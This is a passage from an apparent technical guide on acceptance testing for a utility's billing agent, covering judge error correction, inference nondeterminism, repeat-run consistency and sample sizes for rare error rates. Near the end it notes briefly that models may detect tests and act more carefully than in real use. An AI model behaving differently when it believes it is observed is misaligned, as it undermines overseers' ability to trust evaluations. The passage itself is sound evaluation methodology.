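A judge's accuracy has two parts. Sensitivity is the share of failed runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. Together they determine the failure rate that the utility will observe:

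**Observed failure rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Suppose 0.1% of runs really fail, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. In 100,000 runs, the results would be:

| | Failed runs | Good runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 90 | 999 | 1,089 |
| Judge passes | 10 | 98,901 | 98,911 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

The judge flags 1.09% of the runs, nearly eleven times the true failure rate, and about 92% of its flags are false. Good runs are so common that wrongly flagging even 1% of them produces far more false flags than there are real failures.

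Solving the formula for the true rate gives the correction:

**True rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In this example, the corrected rate is (0.01089 − 0.01) ÷ 0.89, or 0.1%, which matches the true rate. But *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains that the judge's sensitivity and specificity have to be estimated from runs that people have also graded. The paper counts correct answers as positives, so what it calls sensitivity is specificity here, and vice versa. If the true specificity were 99% but the utility estimated it at 99.1%, the corrected rate would be 0.21%, about twice the true rate. If the utility estimated it at 98.9%, the corrected rate would be negative.

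If staff grade 1,000 good runs and find that the judge wrongly flagged 10, the uncertainty in specificity alone adds a margin of about 0.7 percentage points either way to the corrected rate. Reducing that margin to 0.01 points would take nearly five million graded runs, and staff could instead use that effort to grade the test themselves. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that one set of graded runs may not suit every model, so the utility can't assume that figures from the old version of an agent apply to the new one.

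Real judges can be much worse than the one in this example. Advani asked five models to tell false successes from real ones in tau2-bench, using several prompts. No judge had an AUROC above 0.65, even with the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. When staff had time to review 10% of runs, the runs picked by the best judge included 13% of the false successes, while the runs picked by a simple statistical classifier included 72%. Newer models may judge better than these five, but a judge that sees only the conversation still can't check whether the refund is in the ledger.

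Vaghasiya and colleagues had experts review 496 verdicts from four benchmarks and found 92 wrong. The error rates were 13.5% and 30.5% for the two benchmarks that used model judges, and 9.8% and 20.0% for the two that relied mainly on fixed checks. Fixed checks therefore aren't always more accurate than model judges, but their mistakes are easier to fix because they give the same verdict on the same records every time. The judge with the 30.5% error rate wrote new grading criteria for each run. When the researchers ran that whole benchmark 23 times, the agent's score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, partly because the agent's behaviour also varied.

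### When a fixed check should replace the judge

The utility should replace the judge with a deterministic check, one that always gives the same verdict on the same records, whenever the records are enough to decide whether a write failed. Such a check can cover the amount, the account, the number of refunds and whether the identity check came first. For refunds, disconnections and deletions, the utility should not use a judge for the write itself, because the limits on failed writes are far below any judge's error rate.

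Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark on this principle. A judge considers only things like the quality of a reply, and it can't overrule a failed check of the records. The benchmark's verdicts matched those of experts in 401 of 420 runs, and in the other 19 it failed runs that the experts passed. The researchers were testing their own design on their own tasks, but wrongly failing a run is better than wrongly passing one, because staff can find the error by reading the failures.

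Case notes suit a judge better, because their error limit is 1% and no program can tell whether a summary is fair. If the true error rate is 1%, the judge in the example would flag 1.89% of notes, and nearly half of the flags would be real errors. If staff grade 5,000 good notes, the margin of error from specificity falls to about 0.3 points, which is tolerable for a mistake that takes up a few minutes of a clerk's time.

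## Measuring how much the agent varies between identical runs

If the utility runs the same request twice from the same starting records, one run may pass the result check and the other may fail it. For example, the agent may refund the customer's $54 correctly in nine runs and refund it twice in the tenth. The utility can't detect this variation by running each test request once, so it has to run some requests several times and compare what the agent wrote to the records.

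### Random choice of words

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software converts the scores into probabilities and usually uses them to draw the next token at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example with four possible tokens, in which the highest-scoring one has an 87% chance of selection at temperature 0.5, 64% at 1 and 45% at 2. At temperature zero, the software normally takes the highest-scoring token every time.

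A one-token difference can make an agent call a different tool, whereas in a chatbot it often changes only the phrasing. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-support agent handling a refund dispute, which looks up the order in one run and passes the dispute to a person in another. Because each result feeds into the next step, a one-token difference between two runs can lead them to make different changes to live records.

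The random numbers come from a program that repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called a seed. If the model, the input and the arithmetic also stay the same, so does the output. But fixing the seed doesn't stop a database row from changing or prevent a timeout. Reusing a seed also defeats the purpose of measuring variation, because five runs with the same seed are one draw repeated, as Bellibatlu and colleagues point out. The utility should set a seed in the acceptance test only if it will use the same one in production.

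### Rounding at temperature zero

Hosted models can give different outputs for the same input even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this to rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 gives zero because the 0.1 is lost to rounding, while 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) gives 0.1.

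A server handles requests from many customers in a batch, and the batch size affects how the chips group the additions. The resulting differences in the scores are usually too small to matter. But if two tokens are almost tied for the highest score, a tiny difference can swap them, and all the text after that point may change.

Thinking Machines Lab attributes the variation in language models' output to the other requests the server is handling at the same time. It rejects the common explanation that a chip's parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, since repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same chip gives identical results. The billing agent's output can therefore depend on how busy the provider is, and a test on a quiet server may miss errors that occur on a busy Monday morning.

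The effect can be large. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports 80 different outputs in 1,000 identical runs. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found that the accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9% with the batch size and the number and type of chips.

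Short factual outputs seem more stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues repeated clinical prompts 20 times each without sampling, in twelve combinations of model, prompt and seed setting. All twelve gave identical outputs when the machine had no other requests, but four gave varying outputs when it was also handling other requests. Outputs never varied for the prompt that asked only for a number from a patient's notes. A refund amount is also a single number, but the agent first has to decide whether to issue the refund.

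### What deterministic inference achieves

Deterministic inference means running a trained model so that the same input always gives the same output. The model-serving programs vLLM and SGLang offer modes that aim to make a request's output independent of the rest of the batch. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, set a strict standard for such modes, requiring every token score to be identical to the last bit when the model, set-up, prompt and starting point for any random numbers are the same.

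Qin and colleagues tested two versions of each mode. With the model Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four versions met the standard in every comparison. With Gemma 3 4B, all four versions failed some comparisons, and vLLM's mode failed all 90 in which the server processed the prompt in pieces of different sizes. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the chosen token. They also built their own engine, with a machine-checked proof, and it matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models.

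*LLM-42* (2026) found in January that a single request needing deterministic output could cut the whole batch's throughput by 56%, and suggested that this was why people used determinism mainly for debugging and verification. By November, Xin and colleagues had reduced the added time per token to between 4% and 17%, whereas the built-in deterministic modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long as normal. A company that runs its own model therefore has less reason to reject determinism for being slow. A utility that uses a hosted model may have no control over how the provider's servers process its requests.

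An agent can give the same output on every run and still be wrong. If it reads the red decimal digits on a meter as whole units, deterministic inference will make it repeat that mistake every time. Qin and colleagues say that their standard does not guarantee correct output. The draft EU rule that bars models with varying outputs from critical medicines work would not exclude this agent for its mistake.

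A deterministic agent can also respond differently to slightly different inputs. "My bill is too high" and "my bill is to high" are different inputs, and so is the same sentence from a customer with a different balance. Two live requests will rarely match exactly, so determinism would seldom help the billing agent in daily use. It is more useful after an error, when staff can replay the saved inputs, reproduce the wrong refund and check whether a change fixes it.

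### pass@k and pass^k

Two measures describe repeated attempts at the same task. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others:

**pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

**pass^k = p^k**

pass@k suits work where somebody can discard the bad attempts, such as code that a developer tests before using it. It is misleading for refunds, because a correct refund on the fourth attempt doesn't cancel three wrong ones.

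The utility has to calculate both for each task and then average them across tasks. To estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs, it can calculate the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only passes. For example, if four of five runs pass, there are ten ways to choose two of the five, and six of them contain two passes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% pass rate gives 64%, and this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

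### Two agents that both average 90%

Suppose an erratic agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while a steady agent always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth.

| | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erratic agent | 90% | 99.999999% | 43% |
| Steady agent | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Each customer's request normally runs once, so if live requests resemble the test, the erratic agent gets 10% of them wrong, the same as the other agent. Whether an agent meets an error limit depends on this average rate, and pass^8 only shows how the errors are spread.

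The steady agent is easier to make safe, as long as the utility can recognise the failing requests before the agent acts on them. Suppose both agents get 0.1% of refunds wrong, or 50 a year. If all the steady agent's errors involve customers with two accounts at one address, the utility can prevent them by sending those customers to its staff. The erratic agent's errors could affect any refund, so every refund needs a check. Rabanser and colleagues likewise argue that failures on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks allow targeted debugging.

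The erratic agent's one advantage is that the utility can detect many of its errors by running it twice. In the 90% example, both runs go wrong on only 1% of requests if their errors are independent. If the utility makes a write only when both trial runs propose the same one, at most 1% of requests end in a wrong write, though staff have to handle at least 18%. Comparing runs of the steady agent doesn't reveal its errors, because they are the same each time. A test can also miss those errors if it contains no requests of the kind the agent gets wrong.

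The utility might run 100 refund requests ten times each to find out which kind of agent it has. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs end in a wrong refund. If two requests failed all ten times, pass^10 (the share of requests handled correctly in all ten runs) is 98%, and staff can investigate those two requests for a common cause. If 20 requests failed once each, pass^10 is 80%, and there may be no common cause.

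### Same tools, different inputs

Three studies from 2026 measured this kind of variation in real agents. Yagubyan's *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* used simulated office tasks, such as sending emails and scheduling meetings. Bellibatlu and colleagues used clinical tasks. Rabanser and colleagues used airline customer service tasks and GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks that involve web browsing and files.

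| Study | Tasks | Identical runs of each | Temperature | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yagubyan | 19 | 10 | 1 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 3.3 70B |
| Bellibatlu and colleagues | 50 | 5 at each temperature | 0.05 and 0.7 | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B |
| Rabanser and colleagues | 26 airline, 165 GAIA | 5 | 0 where adjustable | 15, from Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) to Gemini 3.5 Flash (May 2026) |

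Yagubyan tested six models over 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call, so any variation had to come from the model. Yagubyan scored each pair of runs in two ways. For tool similarity, Yagubyan counted the tool names that would have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from 1. If one run makes four calls and the other skips one of them, the similarity is 0.75. Input similarity is the share of input values that the two runs have in common at each step.

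Tool similarity averaged 0.87 and input similarity 0.69, so the agents chose tools more consistently than they filled in the inputs. Input similarity was 0.52 for vague requests, such as asking for help preparing for tomorrow's meetings, and 0.72 for clearer ones. Yagubyan concludes that clearer instructions improve consistency more than changing the model would.

Overall, 77.1% of the runs were correct. When a model's tool similarity on a task was at least 0.90, the model was correct 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Input similarity had no significant relationship with correctness, and Yagubyan calls variation in inputs benign.

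That conclusion doesn't carry over to refunds. Many of the inputs that varied were search terms, date formats and message wording, which often made no difference to the result. For a refund, the account and amount are inputs too. Suppose the refund tool takes an account, an amount and an explanatory note. If two runs differ only in the amount, their input similarity is 0.5, the same as if they differ only in the wording of the note. The utility should compare the account and amount separately, and require them to match exactly.

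Yagubyan also suggests monitoring only the first two tool calls, because 60% of the first differences between runs appeared there. For the billing agent, this would miss every refund, because its first two calls look up the account and the meter readings.

### Same verdict, different orders

A benchmark can score several runs the same even when the agent acted differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by running 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a simulated patient-record system, five times with each of two models at each of two temperatures, for a total of 1,000 runs. They compared the complete orders that the agents tried to place, such as medication requests and referrals, and counted only tasks where at least one of the five runs placed an order.

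| | Qwen, 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Some runs placed no order | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Clinical content differed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Runs that passed, all 50 tasks | 31% | 30% | 22% | 18% |

With Llama at temperature 0.7, all 43 tasks produced different orders across five identical runs. In one task, the agent had to record a blood pressure of 118/77. One run entered both figures under the code for the upper reading, another entered 118 under the code for the lower reading, and a third entered 77 under the code for the lower reading. In 22 of the 43 tasks, all five runs failed the benchmark, so the score did not show that the orders differed.

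The 43 out of 43 result depends partly on the number of runs, since more runs give more chances for a difference. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore also report the share of pairs of runs that differed, which was 78% for Llama at 0.7 and 8% for Qwen at 0.05. This share is better for comparing tests with different numbers of runs.

These were small models that failed most of their tasks, and none passed a task all five times while varying what it ordered. The study therefore shows only that weak agents fail in varying ways, and Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a leading model might show none of this variation. Their method is still worth copying. The utility's result check already lists every changed row, so comparing those lists across runs takes little extra work.

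### Reworded requests and injected faults

Identical runs measure how consistently an agent handles one exact input, but customers phrase the same request in many ways. Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five versions of each task in the style of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments. In the airline tasks, the simulated customer wrote this way throughout the conversation.

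They also disrupted the tools with faults such as timeouts, server errors and incomplete replies, and changed the format of the data, for example by renaming fields or writing dates differently. They set the fault rate at 20% of calls, but in the published outline, the program makes up to three recovery attempts, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before it returns an error. If the program worked this way, the agent saw a fault in only about 2% of calls, which may help explain why most models coped so well. The utility should inject faults that reach its agent.

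Their main formulas are simple:

| Measure | Calculation | When the score is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Average over tasks of (2 × share of runs passed − 1)² | Each task always passes or always fails |
| Robustness | Accuracy with the change ÷ accuracy without it, capped at 1 | The change costs no accuracy |
| Predictability | 1 − average of (stated confidence − result)², with a pass as 1 and a failure as 0 | Confidence is 100% for every pass and 0% for every failure |
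| Safety | 1 − share of tasks with a violation × average severity | No violation does harm |

The erratic agent has a true consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64. The steady agent scores 1, as would an agent that failed every task. Scores from five runs are somewhat too high. An agent that succeeded at random half the time should score zero, but five runs per task would give it 0.2 on average.

The robustness ratio is too coarse for the utility. If rewording raises the share of wrong refunds from 0.01% to 0.1%, accuracy falls from 99.99% to 99.9% and the ratio is still 0.999. The utility would do better to compare the error rates directly, which would show a tenfold increase.

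Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Their consistency score also includes whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar resources. They leave out safety, and including it could hide rare but severe harm. Suppose the other three scores are 0.8 and an agent does the most severe kind of harm in 1% of tasks, giving it a safety score of 0.99. The average of all four would be 0.8475, compared with 0.85 for a perfectly safe agent. Even a separate safety score of 0.99 can obscure the scale of the harm, since 1% of the billing agent's refunds is 500 a year. The utility should therefore check the rate of severe violations against its own error limit.

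Outcome consistency was low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but varied the order. For the billing agent, a different order could mean issuing a refund before the identity check. In the airline tasks, most models' stated confidence gave no indication of which runs had failed, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

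Rewording had little effect on the accuracy of most leading models in the airline tasks, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong, because only a few sequences of tool calls are valid. The billing agent's work is more like the airline tasks than GAIA, so rewording may affect it less too.

Staff should check the reworded requests before using them, because a rewording that changes what the customer wants may also change which write is correct. In one published example, three checked bags became three bags that the customer will have "with me", which an airline agent could reasonably treat as hand luggage. That example came from a more aggressive setting than the main tests used.

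### Will better models remove the variation?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs to be measured separately unless models reach perfect accuracy, because two models with the same accuracy can differ in how predictably they fail. They say current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and they expect the gap to persist because researchers keep designing harder benchmarks. Over 24 months of model releases, they found moderate gains in reliability on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

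The reply understates the objection. By their own formula, an agent that averages 99.9% must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.996. The utility's refund requests also don't get harder when researchers publish harder benchmarks. Moreover, consistency can fall while a model improves. As a model goes from never solving a task to solving it half the time and then always, its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0 before returning to 1. Some of the weak trend in consistency may come from models that are partway through this improvement.

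Even so, the utility needs to know how the remaining errors are spread. At 99.9% accuracy, the agent still gets 50 refunds a year wrong. Those errors could be scattered at random or all come from one kind of request, and the average would be the same. The newest models in these studies date from April and May 2026, so the utility should run its own repeated tests on the model it plans to use, with the settings and server load it expects in production.

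## Working out how many test runs are enough

Suppose the billing agent handles 1,000 test refunds and the result check finds no errors. An agent that gets one refund in 1,000 wrong has a 37% chance of producing the same result. Over a year of 50,000 refunds, it would get about 50 wrong, ten times the number the managers will tolerate. The utility needs to know how many test refunds in a row must be error-free to rule out such an agent.

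### A test with no failures

If an agent gets a share p of its writes wrong, it gets any one write right with probability 1 − p. As long as the runs are independent, the chance of n right writes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The utility wants a test so long that an agent at the error limit would rarely get through it. At 95% confidence, "rarely" means 5% of the time:

**(1 − p)^n = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is almost exactly −p, so:

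**n ≈ 3 ÷ p**

The shortcut also gives an upper confidence bound on the failure rate after n runs without a failure. This bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the results, is about 3 ÷ n. Processing 1,000 refunds without an error therefore shows only that the error rate is below about 0.3%, which could still mean 150 wrong refunds a year.

The table applies the exact formula to the billing agent's limits, assuming that nothing outside the agent catches its errors.

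| Tier | Writes | Error limit | Runs needed without a failure | Time to receive that many live requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Case notes | 1% | 299 | About 4 hours |
| 2 | Contact-detail changes | 0.1% | 2,995 | About 4 days |
| 3 | Refunds | 0.01% | 29,956 | About 7 months |
| 4 | Disconnections and account deletions | 0.001% | 299,572 | About 300 years |

The 95% means that an agent at the limit or worse passes the test at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that an agent that has passed is 95% likely to be good, because if the utility tested only bad agents, every agent that passed would be bad.

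### The price of allowing a failure

A test that allows no failures needs the fewest runs, but it rejects many good agents. An agent with half the permitted error rate passes only 22% of the time, and one with a tenth of the permitted rate passes about three times in four. An agent must pass a separate test for each tier, so one with a tenth of the permitted rate in each of Tiers 1 to 3 would pass all three tests only 41% of the time.

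The utility can allow one or two failures if it does more runs. To allow one, it needs about 4.74 ÷ p runs, the number at which an agent at the limit has a 5% chance of failing at most once.

| Failures allowed | Runs needed | Runs for refunds (0.01%) | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 ÷ p | 29,956 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.74 ÷ p | About 47,400 | 31% | 92% |
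| 2 | 6.30 ÷ p | About 63,000 | 39% | 97% |
| 10 | 16.96 ÷ p | About 170,000 | 77% | Almost 100% |

Allowing one failure requires 58% more runs but raises the chance of passing all three tiers from 41% to 77%, which seems worthwhile. The utility can allow ten failures for case notes, because that takes only about 1,700 notes, less than a day's work for the agent. Allowing ten for refunds would take more than three years' worth of requests.

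The utility has to choose the number of runs before the first run. Suppose it plans a test that allows no failures, sees one at run 20,000, then extends the test to 47,400 runs and allows that failure. An agent exactly at the limit then has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%, because it can pass either with no failures in the original test or with one failure in the extended test.

### Rules of thumb

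The published advice is usually to do far fewer runs. Roitman's textbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests running a task 10 to 50 times and requiring safety-critical tasks to succeed every time. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), which describes a way of building agents from tests, recommends 50 runs without a failure for high-risk scenarios such as identity checks, but its experiments did not include this step.

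If an agent passes 50 test runs in a row, we can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below 5.8%. After ten passes in a row, that limit is 26%. An agent that gets one refund in 100 wrong would make about 500 errors a year on 50,000 refunds, yet it would pass the 50-run test 61% of the time and the ten-run test 90% of the time.

*DUCTILE* (2026), which presents a method for using agents in engineering analysis, correctly calculates that it takes 29 consecutive passes to show a success rate of 90%, and 299 to show 99%. But because each run costs money, its rule of thumb is at least ten runs before deployment, with more for critical tasks. Hsu and colleagues also advise more runs where results vary or mistakes have worse consequences, but don't give a number.

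The 50-run rule applies to each task, so a team with 600 refund tasks would complete 30,000 runs, nominally enough to meet the refund limit. Running one refund 50 times is a reasonable way to find out whether an agent handles that request erratically, but it reveals little about any other refund.

### Repeated runs of the same request

The formula (1 − p)^n assumes that each run is a fresh chance to fail. But if an agent always handles a given request in the same way, ten runs of that request are no more informative than one. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, which is 1 if all runs of a task end the same way and 0 if they are no more alike than runs of different tasks. With m runs of each task:

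**Equivalent independent runs = total runs ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × correlation)**

If the utility runs 100 tasks ten times each and the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, the 1,000 runs give as much information as 1,000 ÷ 5.5, or about 182, independent runs. If none of the runs fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is then about 1.6% instead of 0.3%.

Further repeats of the same tasks hardly help. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.5, 100 tasks can never provide more information than 200 independent runs, even if the utility runs each task 1,000 times. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran 500 tasks ten times each, which suits its purpose of studying random variation between runs. In an acceptance test with the same correlation, those 5,000 runs would provide only as much information as about 909 independent runs.

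The utility most needs to know the correlation when a test has no failures, but such a test has no variation to estimate it from. The utility could instead use earlier development runs, in which some tasks failed. The cautious choice is to run each request once in the acceptance test and do the repeated runs separately. Different requests can also be correlated. If a program generates 30,000 refund requests from 100 templates by changing the names and amounts, requests from the same template probably expose the same weaknesses, so the test provides much less evidence than 30,000 independent requests would.

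### Pass, fail and inconclusive

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents, adds a third verdict, inconclusive, to the usual pass and fail. It uses the test results to calculate a 95% confidence interval, the range of success rates reasonably compatible with those results. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole interval is below it. If the required rate lies inside the interval, the result is inconclusive.

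In Bhardwaj's example, the agent has to succeed 85% of the time, and it succeeds in 90% of the test runs. The intervals below come from the paper's formula. (The paper prints slightly different figures, but the verdicts are the same.)

| Runs | Successes | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 78.6% to 95.7% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 82.6% to 94.5% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | 85.1% to 93.4% | Pass |

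The same approach works for rare errors. An agent at the refund limit would average three wrong refunds in 30,000. If the billing agent makes none, it passes. If it makes seven or more, it fails, because an agent at the limit would do that badly only about 3% of the time. Anything from one to six is inconclusive. Even two errors, though below the average of three, are not enough for a pass, because an agent at twice the limit would make two or fewer about 6% of the time. The utility should decide before the test what it will do after an inconclusive result, such as whether it will pay for more runs, because a manager under pressure to launch will be tempted to treat two errors as a pass.

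A test can also look accurate because it leaves every hard case undecided. In *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, Huang (2026) studied comparisons of two agents on only part of a benchmark. Huang allows up to 25% of comparisons to end as "unresolved" and requires the partial test to include every group of tasks. Under these rules, 15% of the tasks were enough in AppWorld and 25% in tau-bench. SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs, needed 90%, and for its sister set SWE-bench Lite even 95% was not enough. A team that always tests a quarter of the tasks may therefore have plenty of evidence on one benchmark and far too little on another.

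### Stopping early

Agent runs can be expensive. Bhardwaj's 7,605 runs cost $227, or about 3 cents each, but Bhardwaj puts the cost of a complex run on a leading model at $5 to $15. At those prices, the 29,956 refund tests could cost from about $900 to about $450,000.

A sequential test can reduce the number of runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The best-known version, devised by the statistician Abraham Wald, compares two possible error rates, one acceptable and one not. After each run, it calculates how many times more likely the results are under one rate than the other, and it stops when that ratio reaches either of two limits fixed in advance. Bhardwaj compares a success rate of 90% with one of 80%. The paper reports that a fixed test needs 109 runs, while the sequential test needs an average of 52 if the true rate is 90% and 34 if it is 80%. The 34 looks like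 a mistake, since the paper's formulas give about 54 in both cases, which is still about half the length of the fixed test.

For refunds, the saving is uneven, and an agent that makes no errors gets none of it. Suppose the utility compares an error rate of 0.001% with one of 0.01%, and accepts a 5% risk of passing the bad agent and a 10% risk of rejecting the good one. An agent that makes no errors passes after about 32,100 runs, slightly more than in the fixed test. Each wrong refund adds about 25,600 runs to the number needed to pass. **No stopping rule can pass an error-free agent in fewer than 29,956 runs** without raising the 5% risk, because an agent with an error rate of 0.01% has more than a 5% chance of making no errors in fewer runs than that.

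Bad agents fail quickly. An agent fails this test if it makes one wrong refund in the first 570 runs, or two in the first 26,000 or so. One that gets 1% of its refunds wrong will almost certainly fail within a few hundred runs, so the utility can try several cheap candidates and pay for the full test only for a good one.

Wald's sequential test controls the risk of a wrong verdict only because its stopping limits stay fixed. Watching the results and stopping when they look good is not a sequential test, because it has no fixed limits and so doesn't control that risk.

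### A test mix that differs from real use

The mix of requests in the test may differ from the agent's operational profile, which is the mix and frequency of requests it will meet in real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of an image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will correctly calculate an accuracy of 94%, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will correctly calculate 86%. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy there is 90.7%.

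Suppose the billing agent gets 0.005% of ordinary refunds wrong, but 0.1% of refunds to customers with two accounts at one address. The overall rate depends on how common those customers are:

| Share of refunds to two-account customers | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.006% |
| 5% | 0.0098% |
| 10% | 0.0145% |

If the real share is 5%, the agent just meets the 0.01% limit. A test set in which only 1% of customers are of this kind would make the agent look much safer than it is. If the share later grows to 10%, the agent will exceed the limit even though its behavior hasn't changed.

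Wiesbrock, who writes mainly about detecting obstacles on railway lines, would build a model of the operating conditions with a probability for each, and draw the tests from that. The utility can more easily take a random sample of last year's refund requests, but it must keep the messy ones. Staff should also try difficult requests they have invented, but in a separate test. Those results help developers find faults, but adding them to the sample would distort the rate.

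A random sample contains few examples of anything rare. If 5% of 29,956 refunds involve two accounts, the sample has about 1,500 such refunds, and finding no errors in them shows only that the error rate for this group is below 0.2%.

### Tuning and retesting

The bound holds only if nobody has adjusted the agent to suit the test. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* describes experiments in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions until the agent passed all the visible tests, while other tests stayed hidden. Agents that passed every visible test also passed 97% of the hidden ones. The researchers then changed the specification, for example by adding a tool or a stricter policy, and repeated the process. This time the successful agents passed only 78% of the hidden tests on average, and the worst passed 51%. The hidden tests contained more rewordings and borderline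 cases, so they may have been harder, but whatever the cause, a perfect score on the visible tests in this second round was a poor guide to performance on the hidden ones.

Test requests that developers have already used are hard to replace for refunds, because a failed test and a retest use up more than a year's supply. Developers should therefore use the acceptance set only when they expect to pass. *READY or Not* (2026) divides its 750 cases, rather than the 12,000 runs made on them, between development and qualification, so no case appears in both.

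Repeating the test on an unchanged agent is no better. An agent exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing each time, so after 14 attempts it is more likely than not to have passed at least once. A utility that wants a second chance can plan for it by reducing the risk of passing such an agent to 2.5% on each attempt. Each attempt then takes about 36,900 refunds instead of 29,956, and the second attempt needs new requests.

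Language models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, perhaps because the customer is called Test User or every account was opened on the same day. If a model acts more carefully when it detects a test, adding runs won't remove the bias, because it affects every run in the same direction. Copies of real requests, with plausible substitutes for the personal details, contain fewer of these clues.

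### Rates too low to show by testing

The 300 years for Tier 4 are a mild case of an old problem. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recall that their work began with a requirement that some safety-critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3 ÷ p shortcut, showing that a system meets this requirement takes three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with 1,000 copies running side by side.

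Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that statistical methods can't establish such rates. They examined two ways of avoiding the long test. One is to use reliability growth models, which extrapolate from the way failures become rarer as developers fix faults, but Butler and Finelli found that these still need too much testing. The other is to have separate teams write the same program and compare the outputs. If two versions fail independently, each once in 100,000 hours, they fail together once in ten billion hours. But nobody can confirm independence by experiment at rates that low. In an earlier version of the paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, they add that the subjective arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it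 as an axiom. A utility faces the same difficulty if it has a second language model approve the first one's disconnections.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, considered a wider range of evidence, including good engineering practice. They accepted that combining several kinds of evidence can support a stronger claim than any one kind alone, but held that the combined evidence would still be far too weak to support rates like these.

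Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, replies that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, they may miss chances to reduce risk if they only follow a standard. The billing agent's first three tiers seem to be cases where reliability can be quantified.

Tier 4 is in between. Its limit of one error in 100,000 writes is far looser than one failure in a billion hours, and at 3 cents a run the utility could simulate 299,572 disconnections for about $9,000. But it has far fewer than 300,000 different and realistic disconnection requests. Ten years of records would supply about 10,000, and handling all of them without an error would show only that the error rate is below 0.03%, a bound thirty times the limit.

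### Prior evidence and simulation

Engineers usually know something about an agent before they test it. They may know that an earlier version worked well or that the design rules out certain errors. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as probabilities and update them with the test results, so fewer runs may be enough.

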